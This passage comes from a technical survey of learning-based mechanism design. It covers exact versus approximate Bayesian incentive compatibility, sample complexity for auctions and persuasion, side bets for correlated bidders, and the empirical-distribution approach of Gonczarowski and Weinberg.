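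Dasgupta and Mishra conclude that a mechanism is DSIC if it has this local robustness and if a person who moves an object up in their report never lowers their chance of getting it. Their proof has a gap because they consider only priors under which everyone's ranking follows the same distribution. Two other people are then as likely to have rankings $(a,b)$ as $(b,a)$, so a zero average determines only the sum of the two terms, not each term. The proof works if the mechanism treats the other people symmetrically, as the probabilistic serial mechanism does, or if each person's distribution can vary separately, as in the lemma above.

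The same distinction matters in auctions. Suppose a bidder who reports 2 receives 1 when the second bidder reports 2 and the third reports 1, and pays 1 when those two reports are swapped. If the two rivals have the same distribution, this bet has an expected value of zero whatever that distribution is. With this bet added, a constraint can therefore bind on average without binding at every profile. Ollár and Penta, in *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation*, characterise the payments that preserve truthful reporting when agents know only that types are identically distributed.

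### A barrier in persuasion

In some problems a designer cannot create slack without losing almost everything. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who sees the state of the world and recommends an action to a receiver. The receiver knows the prior and the sender's policy, but not the state. The sender knows the prior only through samples. A policy is incentive compatible if obeying each recommendation is at least as good for the receiver, on average, as any other action. All payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1, and a policy is *$c$-optimal* if the sender's expected payoff is within $c$ of the best possible.

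Theorem 5.5 concerns algorithms that are exactly incentive compatible and $c$-optimal under every prior, for some constant $c<1$. For any such algorithm and any number $K$, there is a prior with just two actions and two states under which the algorithm needs more than $K$ samples on average.

In the proof, the sender is a city that earns 1 whenever a commuter walks and 0 when the commuter drives. On a sunny day walking is worth 1 to the commuter and driving 0. On a rainy day driving is worth 1 and walking $1-\eta$, say 0.999. Compare two priors. Under the first it always rains, so an incentive compatible policy never recommends walking and the city earns 0. Under the second the chance of sun is $2\eta/(1+2\eta)$, or about one day in 500. If the city now recommends walking every day, the commuter gets

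$$\frac{1+\eta}{1+2\eta}\ \text{ from walking and }\ \frac{1}{1+2\eta}\ \text{ from driving},$$

so the policy is incentive compatible and the city earns 1.

Suppose the city's algorithm draws ten samples and also sees today's weather. Under the second prior, there is about a 98 per cent chance that all eleven observations show rain. The algorithm must then recommend driving, as it would under the first prior, so the city earns at most about 0.02. More samples would help for this $\eta$, but the same problem would return with a smaller $\eta$.

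In Dughmi and Xu's model, the algorithm draws new samples for each recommendation, and the receiver's expected payoff averages over those samples. Their example also applies to a city that fixes its policy from ten past days and accepts a failure probability $\delta$. If it always rains, all ten days in the data are rainy, so after such data the city can recommend walking in the rain with probability at most $\delta$. Under the second prior, the city earns at most about $\delta+0.02$.

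Allowing the commuter to lose 0.001 by obeying removes the barrier in this example, because the city can then recommend walking every day under either prior. Dughmi and Xu show that approximate versions of both goals are always achievable together. Their algorithm places the true state at random among fresh samples, for a total of

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{256\,n^2}{\varepsilon^4}\log\frac{4n}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

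states, where $n$ is the number of actions. It computes the best policy for these $K$ states under which disobedience never gains more than $\varepsilon$, and sends that policy's recommendation for the true state. Given the $K$ states, each is equally likely to be the true one, so the bound on disobedience carries over to the prior. For two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 45 million samples, though this is only what the proof requires.

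Setting $\varepsilon=0$ in the computation makes the algorithm exactly incentive compatible for any $K$, but the sender may earn far less than the optimum. The exact optimum can't always be reached either. Dughmi and Xu give priors with three actions and three states for which no bounded number of samples is enough in the worst case, even if the receiver is allowed to gain up to a constant below 1/4 by disobeying.

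The barrier arises because the city's best payoff jumps from 0 to 1 between two priors that are almost impossible to tell apart. In the two-bidder auction, the best revenue, $2p(2-p)$, changes gradually with $p$, and the seller can create slack by lowering the fee.

### Correlated bidders and side bets

When bidders' values are correlated, the best revenue can also jump. Crémer and McLean's auction collects the item's full value on average. It starts with a second-price auction and adds a side bet, in which each bidder pays or receives an amount that depends only on the rivals' reports. Since a bidder's own report does not affect this amount, reporting truthfully remains a best response whatever the rivals report. The seller sets the bets so that each type expects to lose on the bet exactly what it expects to gain in the auction.

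For example, let two bidders each value an item at 1 (the low type) or 2 (the high type) with equal probability, and suppose the seller estimates that their values match with probability 2/3. Under this estimate, a high type expects to gain 1/3 in the second-price auction, because it gains 1 when the rival is a low type, and a low type expects 0. The seller adds a side bet that pays each bidder 1/3 if the rival reports 1 and charges 2/3 if the rival reports 2. A low type breaks even on the bet and a high type loses 1/3 on average, so both expect zero overall. If the true probability of a match is 0.7, a high type expects to lose about 0.07. The estimation error therefore violates individual rationality, but truthful reporting is still optimal.

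Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, remove this error for a seller who knows that the true prior is one of finitely many candidates. Their bets depend on fresh samples as well as on the rivals' reports. In the example, suppose the values match with probability either 2/3 or 3/4, and the seller does not know which. One sampled pair of values is enough. Solving the equations for both candidates gives these charges, where a negative number is a payment to the bidder:

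| Rival's report | Sampled values match | Sampled values differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 3 |

Under either candidate, both types expect zero utility and the seller collects the full value. The seller does not need to know which candidate is true, and could not learn it from a single pair.

Suppose the family contains $m$ candidates that span a linear space of dimension $d$. Suppose also that each candidate satisfies Crémer and McLean's condition that a bidder's different values imply linearly independent distributions over the rivals' values. Fu and colleagues prove that $m-d+1$ samples are then enough. Two distinct candidates need one sample, while ten candidates that are all mixtures of the same two distributions need at most nine. For any $m$ and any $d < m$, the construction fails on some families with one sample fewer, so the bound is tight.

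Identifying the prior first can take far more data than using samples in the bets. Fu and colleagues draw two values independently from a distribution in which the chance of a value of at least $k$ is $1/k$, up to a maximum $h$. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the higher value goes to the first bidder under one candidate prior and to the second bidder under the other; otherwise the assignment is random. Distinguishing the two priors takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. A DSIC auction that uses no samples and is interim IR under both priors earns at most a constant, while the full value grows with $\log h$. If the bets use one sample, the seller collects the full value.

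These guarantees hold on average over the sample. Tang, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals*, describe the samples in this auction as public, and publishing them leaves honesty optimal. But suppose that, before deciding whether to take part, a high type in the example sees a sampled pair whose values differ. If values match with probability 2/3, this bidder expects to gain 1/3 in the auction and lose 4/3 on the bet. The auction is therefore individually rational only for bidders who commit before they see the sample. In the model where a seller learns a mechanism from past data and then announces it, bidders would face one column of the table, and some types would expect a loss.

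Fu and colleagues leave the case of infinite families open. In the example, if the candidates' matching probabilities approach 1/2, where the two values are independent, the side bets for a known prior grow without limit. At 0.51, the bidder receives about 12 or pays about 12.5 for a chance at an item worth at most 2. With a fixed number of samples, an auction is a finite table of allocations and payments, so its revenue and the bidders' expected utilities change continuously with the matching probability. If the auction is BIC and interim IR for every candidate, it is therefore also BIC and interim IR at 1/2, where no such auction earns more than 1.5. As the matching probability approaches 1/2, the auction's revenue thus approaches at most 1.5, although a seller who knew the prior could collect almost 1.75. Letting each bidder expect a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ would raise this bound by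 only $2\varepsilon$. Albert, Conitzer and Stone proved an impossibility of this kind in 2017 for infinite sequences of priors that approach independence.

*Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of side bets to auctions that neural networks learn from data. It adds to each bidder's payment a learned term that depends only on the others' bids, and the auctions stay exactly DSIC. Training penalises violations of individual rationality but does not eliminate them, and Sun and colleagues bound how much larger the violations can be on new data.

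### Independent bidders

None of these results rules out, in general, a procedure that is exactly BIC with probability $1-\delta$ and earns close to the best revenue from independent bidders. The lemma excludes mechanisms whose constraints bind only on average, but a mechanism with a little slack might earn almost as much. A known limit on transformations that have only sample access to the prior rules out one way to get such a mechanism. Correlated item values can require exponentially many samples, but this is a limit on the amount of data rather than on exactness.

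Slack is harder to provide when types are continuous, because a bidder can tell an arbitrarily small lie. In the auction where the winner pays half of their own report, a bidder with value $t$ gains only $(t-r)^2/2$ under the uniform prior by reporting $t$ instead of $r$, which is 0.00005 for a lie of 0.01. If the chance that a rival's value is below $r$ is really $r^{1.01}$ instead of $r$, almost every bidder does best to report about half a per cent more than their true value.

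## What ε-BIC promises, and whether a small incentive to lie matters

Even when a seller cannot guarantee that bidders gain nothing by lying, the seller can often guarantee that they gain little. This weaker guarantee is called ε-BIC. Gonczarowski and Weinberg's results for several bidders and several items rely on it, as do those of Brustle and colleagues.

### The definition and its relatives

A mechanism is ε-BIC under the prior $D$ if no type has a misreport gain above $\varepsilon$:

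$$U_i(t_i,t_i)\;\ge\;U_i(t_i,r_i)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every bidder } i,\text{ every true type } t_i\text{ and every report } r_i.$$

As with BIC, the gain from lying is averaged over rivals' types, assuming they report honestly. The bound must hold for every type, however rare, and for every lie that type could tell. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives BIC. *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) describes the same condition as an ε-Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying when everyone else is honest.

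Related conditions differ in which gains they average and which types they cover:

| Condition | What must not exceed $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| ε-DSIC | The gain of every type against every combination of rivals |
| ε-BIC | The gain of every type, averaged over rivals |
| (ε,q)-BIC | The same, but with a share $q$ of types exempt |
| Ex-ante version | The gain averaged over rivals and over the bidder's own type |

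Makur and colleagues define (ε,q)-BIC, which suits correlated types because an estimate of a joint distribution can be accurate overall and still badly wrong about the rivals a rare type should expect. Their formula applies the share $q$ to each lie separately, so different types may be tempted by different lies. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, study the ex-ante version alongside ε-BIC. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (2020) pairs ε-BIC with a bound on expected ex-post regret, calculated as if the bidder picked the best lie after seeing the rivals' reports.

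ε-DSIC implies ε-BIC, which implies both (ε,q)-BIC and the ex-ante version. The converses fail, sometimes by a wide margin. The painting auction in which the winner pays half of their own report is exactly BIC under the uniform prior. But a bidder of type 1 who knew that the rival's value was close to 0 could gain almost 0.5 by lying, so the auction is ε-DSIC only for $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.5.

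Averaging over a bidder's own type can hide a large gain in the same way. Suppose a seller turns away a bidder with value 3 because that value was missing from her data. The bidder could gain about 0.75 by reporting 2. If one bidder in 10,000 has this value and nobody else gains by lying, the average gain is only 0.000075. By Markov's inequality, if the average gain is $\varepsilon$, at most a share $q$ of types can gain more than $\varepsilon/q$, so an average of 0.001 still allows 1 per cent of types to gain 0.1.

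### Reading ε against the value scale

The number $\varepsilon$ is an amount of money, so whether it is small depends on how much the items are worth. Brustle and colleagues assume item values between 0 and $H$, and for a given error in the estimated distribution, the gain from lying that they allow grows in proportion to $H$. *Reducing Revenue to Welfare Maximization* (2013) builds the scale into the definition, so that a lie may gain at most $\varepsilon$ times the maximum value, multiplied by the number of items the liar expects to receive if that number is above one. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a maximum value of \$1,000, a bidder who expects three items from a lie may gain up to \$30.

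Even a small fraction of $H$ can be a weak guarantee if bidders rarely win. Suppose $n$ bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest report wins and pays its own amount. An honest bidder then earns nothing. The largest misreport gain belongs to a bidder with value 1, who does best to report $1-1/n$, for a gain of

$$\frac1n\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{n-1}.$$

The most a bidder can expect to gain by lying in this auction is 0.25 with two bidders and about 0.0037 with a hundred. With a hundred bidders, the auction is therefore 0.0037-BIC even though honest bidders gain nothing from it, mainly because each bidder has little chance of winning.

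### How small a few thousand samples make ε

The two-bidder auction with a fee of $2-\hat p$ gives the simplest guarantee from data. Its misreport gain never exceeds $|\hat p-p|$, the error in the seller's estimate, from $N$ past values, of the chance that a bidder has value 2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sample share strays far from the true probability:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

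Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, the auction is ε-BIC with probability at least 95 per cent, with $\varepsilon\approx0.043$ if $N=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon\approx0.0043$ if $N=100{,}000$. If the two possible values were \$1 million and \$2 million, an ε of 0.043 would be \$43,000.

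Increasing precision requires many more additional samples than increasing confidence. To reach $\varepsilon=0.01$ at $\delta=0.05$, the seller needs about 18,400 samples. Cutting $\delta$ fiftyfold, to 0.001, only about doubles that number. The bound is also conservative. With $p=0.5$ and 1,000 samples, the gain exceeds 0.026 only about 5 per cent of the time.

A failure probability of $\delta=0.05$ allows up to 5 per cent of data sets to produce an auction in which some type gains more than $\varepsilon$ by lying. In auctions produced from the other data sets, the limit of $\varepsilon$ holds for every type, whereas (ε,q)-BIC exempts a share of types set by $q$.

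### What happens if bidders take the ε

Gonczarowski and Weinberg define an auction's expected revenue as what bidders pay on average when they report their true values. But under an ε-BIC mechanism, bidders may do better by lying, and a rational bidder has no reason to refuse even a small gain. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2021) explicitly assumes that, among all reports within $\varepsilon$ of the buyer's best, the buyer chooses the one the seller likes most, so revenue calculated this way is a best case.

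The auction with the fee can do much worse than its best case. Let $p=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.496$, so the fee is 1.504 and no type can gain more than 0.004 by lying. If both bidders are honest, the seller earns 1.504 on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where high types report 2 about 99 per cent of the time, she still earns 1.492.

But there is another equilibrium, in which the second bidder always reports 1. Against an honest rival, a high type who reports 1 earns 0 instead of losing 0.004. The first bidder, now without competition, nets 0.496 by honestly reporting a value of 2. Neither bidder can gain by reporting differently, and the seller earns 0.752, half what she calculated. The item also goes unsold half the time instead of a quarter.

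Exact BIC would not rule this out. If $\hat p=p$, a high type with an honest rival is indifferent between the two reports, so the second bidder may still always report 1. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) notes that exact truthfulness only means a player *weakly* prefers the truth. Honesty by both bidders is one equilibrium when $\hat p=p$, but it is not an equilibrium when $\hat p=0.496$.

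The seller can remove the bad equilibrium by leaving some slack. At a price of 1.4, a low type never reports 2, so each bidder faces a rival who reports 2 at most half the time. A high type then nets at least 0.1 by reporting honestly, so honest reporting is the only equilibrium.

### Many small lies

Small gains can also do damage when many people act on them. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, examine McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism, which chooses an option at random, with higher probability for options that score better on the reports. The mechanism is *differentially private*, meaning that changing one report changes the probability of any outcome by at most a small factor.

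Suppose a seller uses this method to price a download for 1,000 buyers. Ninety per cent of them value it at 1 and the rest at 0.5. The seller asks for their values and then posts a single price, either 1 or 0.5. If $k$ buyers report 1, she posts the price of 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.02\,(k-500)}}.$$

With honest reports, $k$ is about 900, the price is 1 with probability above 99.9 per cent, and revenue is about 900. One report changes the probability of the lower price by at most half a percentage point, and a buyer with value 1 gains 0.5 from the lower price. No buyer can therefore gain more than 0.0025 by lying, whatever the others report, so the mechanism is 0.0025-DSIC.

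Yet every buyer with value 1 does best to report 0.5. This lie raises the chance of the low price and has no drawback, since anyone may buy at the posted price. If all these buyers lie, the price is almost certainly 0.5 and revenue falls to 500. If the number of buyers grows and the factor 0.02 is reduced in proportion, the largest gain from a lie shrinks towards zero, but the seller still loses 44 per cent of her revenue.

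Nissim and colleagues object that in approximately truthful mechanisms every strategy is approximately dominant, so honesty has no particular advantage. They add that a lie can be dominant and leave the designer worse off. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) repeats the first objection.

Nissim and colleagues propose occasionally running a different mechanism that punishes lies. Suppose that 1 per cent of the time the seller ignores the formula, sets a price of 0.75, and sells to exactly those buyers who reported 1. A buyer with value 1 who reported 0.5 then misses a gain of 0.25, an expected loss of 0.0025. The lie gains at most 0.0025 in the other 99 per cent of cases, or 0.002475 on average, which is less than the expected loss. A buyer with value 0.5 who reported 1 would have to pay 0.75. Honesty is now strictly dominant, and expected revenue is about 898.

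The general construction assumes finitely many types, so that every lie lowers the agent's utility by at least some fixed amount when the punishing mechanism runs. If values are continuous, a slight lie may lower it by almost nothing.

### Whether bidders would find the lie

One reply to the objection is that finding a profitable lie takes effort and information. To gain the 0.004 in the auction with the fee, a bidder must know that $p$ is above 0.496. A bidder who has only the seller's data will estimate $p$ at 0.496 and see no reason to lie.

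A bidder would be slow to notice a small average loss from experience. An honest high type nets 0.496 after winning and −1.504 after losing. Because these results vary so much, an average loss of 0.004 would stand out by two standard errors only after about 190,000 auctions as a high type, compared with about 300 for a loss of 0.1.

This protects a seller from occasional bidders better than from software. A program that entered 10,000 such auctions a day as a high type would collect enough data in less than three weeks, and could then save about 40 a day, which is twenty times the value of an item. The reply fails completely in the download example, because a buyer needs no data to know that understating helps.

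*Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) strengthens ε-BIC so that honesty remains approximately best even if a limited number of other players lie. This protects an honest bidder, but not necessarily the seller's revenue. In the download mechanism, a bidder's gain from lying is at most 0.0025 however many others lie, but revenue still collapses.

Defenders can also point out that most real auctions are not truthful. Balcan and colleagues note that nearly all combinatorial auctions in use, where bidders bid on bundles of items, can be manipulated, and that several large display advertising exchanges had recently moved to first-price auctions. But everyone expects bidders in a first-price auction to bid below their values, whereas the revenue calculated for an ε-BIC mechanism depends on bidders reporting their values honestly.

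### Large markets

In a large market, one participant may have almost no influence on prices. Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, define a mechanism as strategy-proof in the large if the gain from misreporting tends to zero as the number of participants grows. This must hold for every distribution that gives each type positive probability, when the others' reports are drawn independently from it. Approximate BIC has to hold only for the true prior, while approximate DSIC has to hold against every combination of reports, including rare ones in which a single bid moves the price a long way.

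Suppose $n$ bidders with uniform values between 0 and 1 each want one of $n/2$ identical items. If winners pay their own bids, an honest bidder with value 1 earns nothing but could earn almost 0.5 by bidding slightly more than 0.5, however large $n$ is. If all winners pay the lowest winning bid, a single bidder can hardly move the price when $n$ is large, so the gain from lying shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.

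Azevedo and Budish prove that the gain from lying shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ if no participant ever prefers someone else's outcome. If this is true only after a lottery breaks ties, their bound on the gain shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-1/4}$.

They argue that their criterion predicts actual behaviour better than exact truthfulness does. They cite studies of government securities auctions that found considerable underbidding when winners paid their own bids, but negligible underbidding when all winners paid the same price, even with as few as 13 bidders. In 2013 the Wharton business school adopted a course-allocation mechanism that is truthful only in the large, and told its students that each was one of 1,600 and could not influence prices.

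These comparisons are between whole formats, which also differ in how easily people can spot a profitable lie, so they do not show how large $\varepsilon$ must be before people lie. Even an $\varepsilon$ of zero does not guarantee honesty. Azevedo and Budish cite survey evidence that some American medical graduates misreport their preferences in the national matching system for hospital posts, where honesty is a dominant strategy for them. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people lied significantly less under truthful mechanisms than under easily manipulated ones, and less still when they could easily see why honesty was best.

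The large-market reply is also weaker for a learned mechanism, because the $\varepsilon$ from estimation depends on the number of past samples, and more samples don't add bidders to a two-bidder auction. Even in a large market, the reply relies on people ignoring tiny gains. If its factor shrinks as the market grows, the download mechanism satisfies Azevedo and Budish's definition, even though lying is a dominant strategy at every market size.

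In a large market, participants' current reports can also replace past data. Azevedo and Budish construct a mechanism that collects everyone's reported type, computes the empirical distribution of these reports, and plays the equilibrium strategy for that distribution on each participant's behalf. If the original mechanism's equilibria change continuously with the prior, the new mechanism is strategy-proof in the large, and its outcomes match the original ones in the limit.

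### Beliefs that differ from the prior

Exact BIC depends on bidders' beliefs too. The gain that a mistaken bidder perceives can grow with the total variation distance $\tau$ between the bidder's belief about the rivals' types and the truth. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Let $R$ be the most by which the advantage of honesty over a lie can vary with the rivals' types. In an ε-BIC mechanism, the bidder then perceives a gain of at most

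$$\varepsilon+R\,\tau.$$

In the auction with the fee, $R=1$. If the true probability of a high value is 0.50 and the seller has set exactly the right fee, a high type who believes the probability is 0.51 still expects to gain 0.01 by lying. Removing a real gain of 0.004 makes little difference to such a bidder.

This reply is convincing when bidders know no more than the seller, but less so when they know the market well. Bidders' own mistakes may differ and give only some of them a reason to lie, whereas a fee that is too high gives every well-informed high type the same reason to lie.

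A designer can also treat beliefs as private information and ask bidders to report them. Ozbek (2026), in *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning*, does this for bidders who privately know how likely they are to value an item highly and how much it costs to find out. The seller must then deter bidders from misreporting their beliefs. The resulting mechanisms are exactly BIC under an assumed distribution of beliefs and costs, so the designer still needs a prior.

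### Bidders who learn from the mechanism

Bidders can also learn from the mechanism itself. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) gives the example of a seller who knows whether demand is high or low, each of which is equally likely. A buyer values the good at 1 or 1/2, and the probability of the higher value is 2/3 when demand is high and 1/3 when it is low. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high.

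A buyer with value 1 thinks demand is high with probability 2/3, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer with value 1/2 expects to pay 1/2. Both are willing to take part once, and the seller collects the full value of the good, 0.75 on average. But if the buyer returns while demand is unchanged, she already knows the state from the first sale and will not pay 3/2 again.

Doval and Smolin prove that when values are private and buyers who learn in this way face a fixed mechanism, the designer can do no better than to use, in each state, the mechanism that would be best if everyone knew the state. In the example, the seller then earns 1/2 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high, about 0.58 on average.

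A seller's data can serve as the hidden state. In the auction with the fee, anyone who knows how the seller set the fee can work out $\hat p$. This is harmless in that auction because a bidder who adopts $\hat p$ as their own belief expects no gain from lying. Other mechanisms are less safe. Doval and Smolin cite computer science work in which bidders with learning algorithms exploit auction formats whose designers did not account for learning.

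### Data that bidders supply

Guarantees for learned mechanisms usually assume that past values are true and that the people who supplied them have no stake in the new mechanism. In Cole and Roughgarden's example of Yahoo!'s keyword auctions, the data were past bids. But according to Balcan and colleagues, search advertising typically uses variants of the generalised second-price auction, which is not truthful. Bids in such an auction can differ from values even if bidders aren't thinking about future prices.

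Bidders who expect to return have another reason to lie. Balcan and colleagues note that auctions that are truthful when run once generally stop being truthful if the organiser uses the bids to adjust later auctions. Suppose the seller of the download sets this year's price from last year's 1,000 reports, of which 550 were honest reports of 1. She charges 1 with probability 73 per cent. A firm that supplied 100 of those 550 reports could have cut this probability to 27 per cent by reporting 0.5 each time, while a buyer with a single report could have moved it by only half a percentage point.

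Differential privacy limits this kind of influence. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* bounds the gain from one false report by $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter, and the gain for $k$ people who lie together by $2k\varepsilon$. This approximate truthfulness can survive repeated use better than exact truthfulness, because using two such mechanisms together raises the bound for one false report only to $4\varepsilon$, whereas combining two exactly truthful mechanisms can destroy truthfulness. But for the firm with 100 reports and a privacy parameter of 0.02, the bound is 4, which guarantees nothing because utilities run from 0 to 1.

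Han and colleagues study a related problem, in which a badly designed mechanism encourages lies that corrupt the data for later rounds. Their designer starts with payments large enough to keep people honest under a wide range of possible beliefs, and lowers them as the estimates improve. With high probability, everyone has reason to be truthful throughout. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ participants, the designer spends more than a fully informed one would, and the difference grows in proportion to $N\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. No adaptive mechanism can do better in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that participants care only about the current round, so it does not cover a firm that lies this year to get a lower price next year.

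## Optimising against the empirical distribution

The most direct way to get an ε-BIC mechanism from data is to treat the samples as if they were the prior. The seller finds the most profitable BIC mechanism for the empirical distribution and runs it on real bidders. Gonczarowski and Weinberg prove that, with a few adjustments, this works for several bidders and several items. With high probability, no type can gain much by lying under the true prior, and the seller earns almost as much as from the best mechanism of this kind. The number of samples needed grows polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the number of bidders and items. Computer scientists conventionally regard polynomial growth as manageable and exponential growth as too fast (Gonczarowski, 2023, *Multi-Item Mechanisms*, lecture slides).

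### The theorem

There are $n$ bidders and $m$ items, and each bidder's value for each item has its own distribution on $[0,H]$. As before, the values are independent and the seller knows only $H$. Bidders may value bundles in almost any way, provided their valuations are *Lipschitz*: if a bidder's value for one item changes by $g$, that bidder's value for any outcome changes by at most $Lg$, for some constant $L$. Additive valuations satisfy this with $L=1$, as do those of a bidder who wants only one item or for whom one item is worthless without another.

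The seller chooses a grid step $g$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and takes $N$ samples from each distribution. If $N$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ her mechanism is IR and $4mLg$-BIC under the true prior, and its expected revenue is at most

$$4nmL\left(g+\sqrt{2Hg}\right)$$

below that of the best IR and $4mLg$-BIC mechanism. Apart from logarithmic factors, "large enough" means

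$$N\approx\frac{H^2}{g^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+\frac{nmH}{g}\right).$$

The theorem assumes a seller with unlimited computing power. Gonczarowski and Weinberg also obtain exact truthfulness for a single bidder, or for bidders whose types are single numbers. They leave open whether polynomially many samples are enough for exact truthfulness in general.

### From samples to an auction

The algorithm has five steps:

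1. Round every sample down to a multiple of $g$.
2. Form the empirical distribution $\hat D$ of the rounded samples, a product of $nm$ distributions.
3. Find the BIC and IR mechanism with the highest expected revenue under $\hat D$. An *optimisation oracle*, a subroutine that the theorem takes for granted, does this.
4. Extend this mechanism to bidders who report a value missing from the samples, by treating them as the sampled type that would earn them the most under $\hat D$.
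5. In the live auction, round each bid down to the grid, apply the extended mechanism, and charge every bidder $mLg$ less than it prescribes.

The discount in the last step protects individual rationality. Rounding changes up to $m$ values by less than $g$ each, so an outcome may be worth up to $mLg$ less to the actual bidder than to a bidder with the rounded values. The discount is the same for every report, so it does not affect the bidder's choice between reporting truthfully and lying.

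The fourth step, taken literally, can make a bidder pay more than the item is worth to them. Suppose a seller faces one bidder and all her samples are 0.5, so she sets the price at 0.5. A bidder with value 0.3 is then treated as having value 0.5, pays 0.5, and loses 0.2. The seller can prevent this by adding an option for bidders with unsampled values to get nothing and pay nothing. Sampled types have no reason to claim this option, because truthful reporting never gives them negative utility.

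### Why the winning mechanism may be a fluke

If the seller fixed a mechanism before seeing the data, its average revenue over the samples would be a good estimate of its expected revenue. But she picks the mechanism that does best on these samples, which may do well because of quirks in those samples. Gonczarowski calls this overfitting, where a mechanism tailored to a slightly noisy version of the prior could perform very poorly on the prior itself. The seller therefore needs uniform convergence, meaning that sample averages are close to true expectations for every mechanism she might have picked.

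Earlier work achieved this by restricting the seller to simple auctions. Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2016), in *Learning Simple Auctions*, bound the *pseudo-dimension* of several classes of such auctions, which measures how many samples a class can fit arbitrarily well. For example, a seller might set a separate price for each item and face one buyer with additive values. As the price of an item rises past the $N$ sampled values, the set of sampled buyers who would buy it changes at most $N$ times. One item therefore allows at most $N+1$ patterns of sales, and $m$ items allow at most $(N+1)^m$. Within a pattern, revenue is linear in the prices. These limits leave the class too little freedom to fit noise in a large sample.

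However, simple auctions guarantee only a fraction of the best revenue. For one buyer with additive, independent values, either pricing each item separately or setting one price for the whole bundle earns at least a sixth of the optimum. Even for one buyer, an optimal auction may need lotteries and infinitely many options. Gonczarowski and Weinberg had no description of optimal auctions that would let them bound the auctions' complexity, so they counted the possible data sets instead.

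### Counting the possible outputs

The seller's mechanism depends on the data only through $\hat D$. Let $K=\lceil H/g\rceil$ be the number of grid steps. In each of the $nm$ distributions that make up $\hat D$, the probability of any grid value is one of $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$, which gives $N+1$ possibilities. The number of empirical distributions that could ever arise is therefore at most

$$(N+1)^{nmK}.$$

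If $H/g$ is a whole number, the grid has $K+1$ values, but the bound still holds because the probabilities sum to one, so the first $K$ determine the last. For example, with $H=1$, $g=0.5$ and $N=2$, each distribution places two samples on the values 0, 0.5 and 1. There are six such distributions, and the bound is nine.

The oracle must be deterministic, so that the same $\hat D$ always leads to the same mechanism. Before collecting any data, the seller could then, in principle, list every mechanism the algorithm might produce. Some of these mechanisms fit implausible data sets, but the list is finite and does not depend on chance.

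For each mechanism on the list, the sample must give a good estimate of expected revenue and of every interim utility. With $n$ bidders, about $K^m$ rounded types for each, and as many possible reports, there are about $nK^{2m}$ interim utilities, a number that does not depend on $N$.

The *union bound* now finishes the count. It states that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If there are $Q$ quantities to estimate, it is enough for each estimate to fail with probability at most $\delta/Q$. Here

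$$\ln Q\approx nmK\ln(N+1)+2m\ln K+\ln n.$$

The number of mechanisms $Q$ depends on $N$ only through the base, not the exponent, so $\ln Q$ grows with the logarithm of $N$. The probability that a single estimate fails shrinks exponentially in $N$, which outweighs the growth in the number of mechanisms once $N$ is large enough.

For two bidders and two items with additive values, $L=1$. If $H=1$, $g=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and there are about 428,000 samples from each distribution, the number of mechanisms is at most roughly $2\times10^{225}$, and each has 20,000 interim utilities. The failure probability for each utility is at most about $1.4\times10^{-231}$, so these probabilities sum to at most about 0.05. Ten times as many samples would multiply the bound on the number of mechanisms by $10^{40}$ but lower the bound on each failure probability to about $10^{-2323}$.

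### Averages over recombined samples

Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average over $N$ independent draws. Expected revenue under $\hat D$ instead averages over every combination of sampled values across bidders and items, and these combinations are not independent because they reuse the same samples.

Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, prove the inequality that the argument needs. Let $D$ be a product of any number of discrete distributions, let $\hat D$ be the product of their empirical versions with $N$ samples each, and let $f$ take values between 0 and 1. Then for any error $a>0$,

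$$\Pr\Big(\big|\mathbb{E}_{\hat D}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[f]\big|>a\Big)\;\le\;\frac4a\,e^{-a^2N/8}.$$

The proof sorts the combinations into groups. With two distributions and samples $a_1,a_2,a_3$ and $b_1,b_2,b_3$, there are nine pairs, which form three groups:

| Group | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No shift | $(a_1,b_1),\ (a_2,b_2),\ (a_3,b_3)$ |
| Shift by one | $(a_1,b_2),\ (a_2,b_3),\ (a_3,b_1)$ |
| Shift by two | $(a_1,b_3),\ (a_2,b_1),\ (a_3,b_2)$ |

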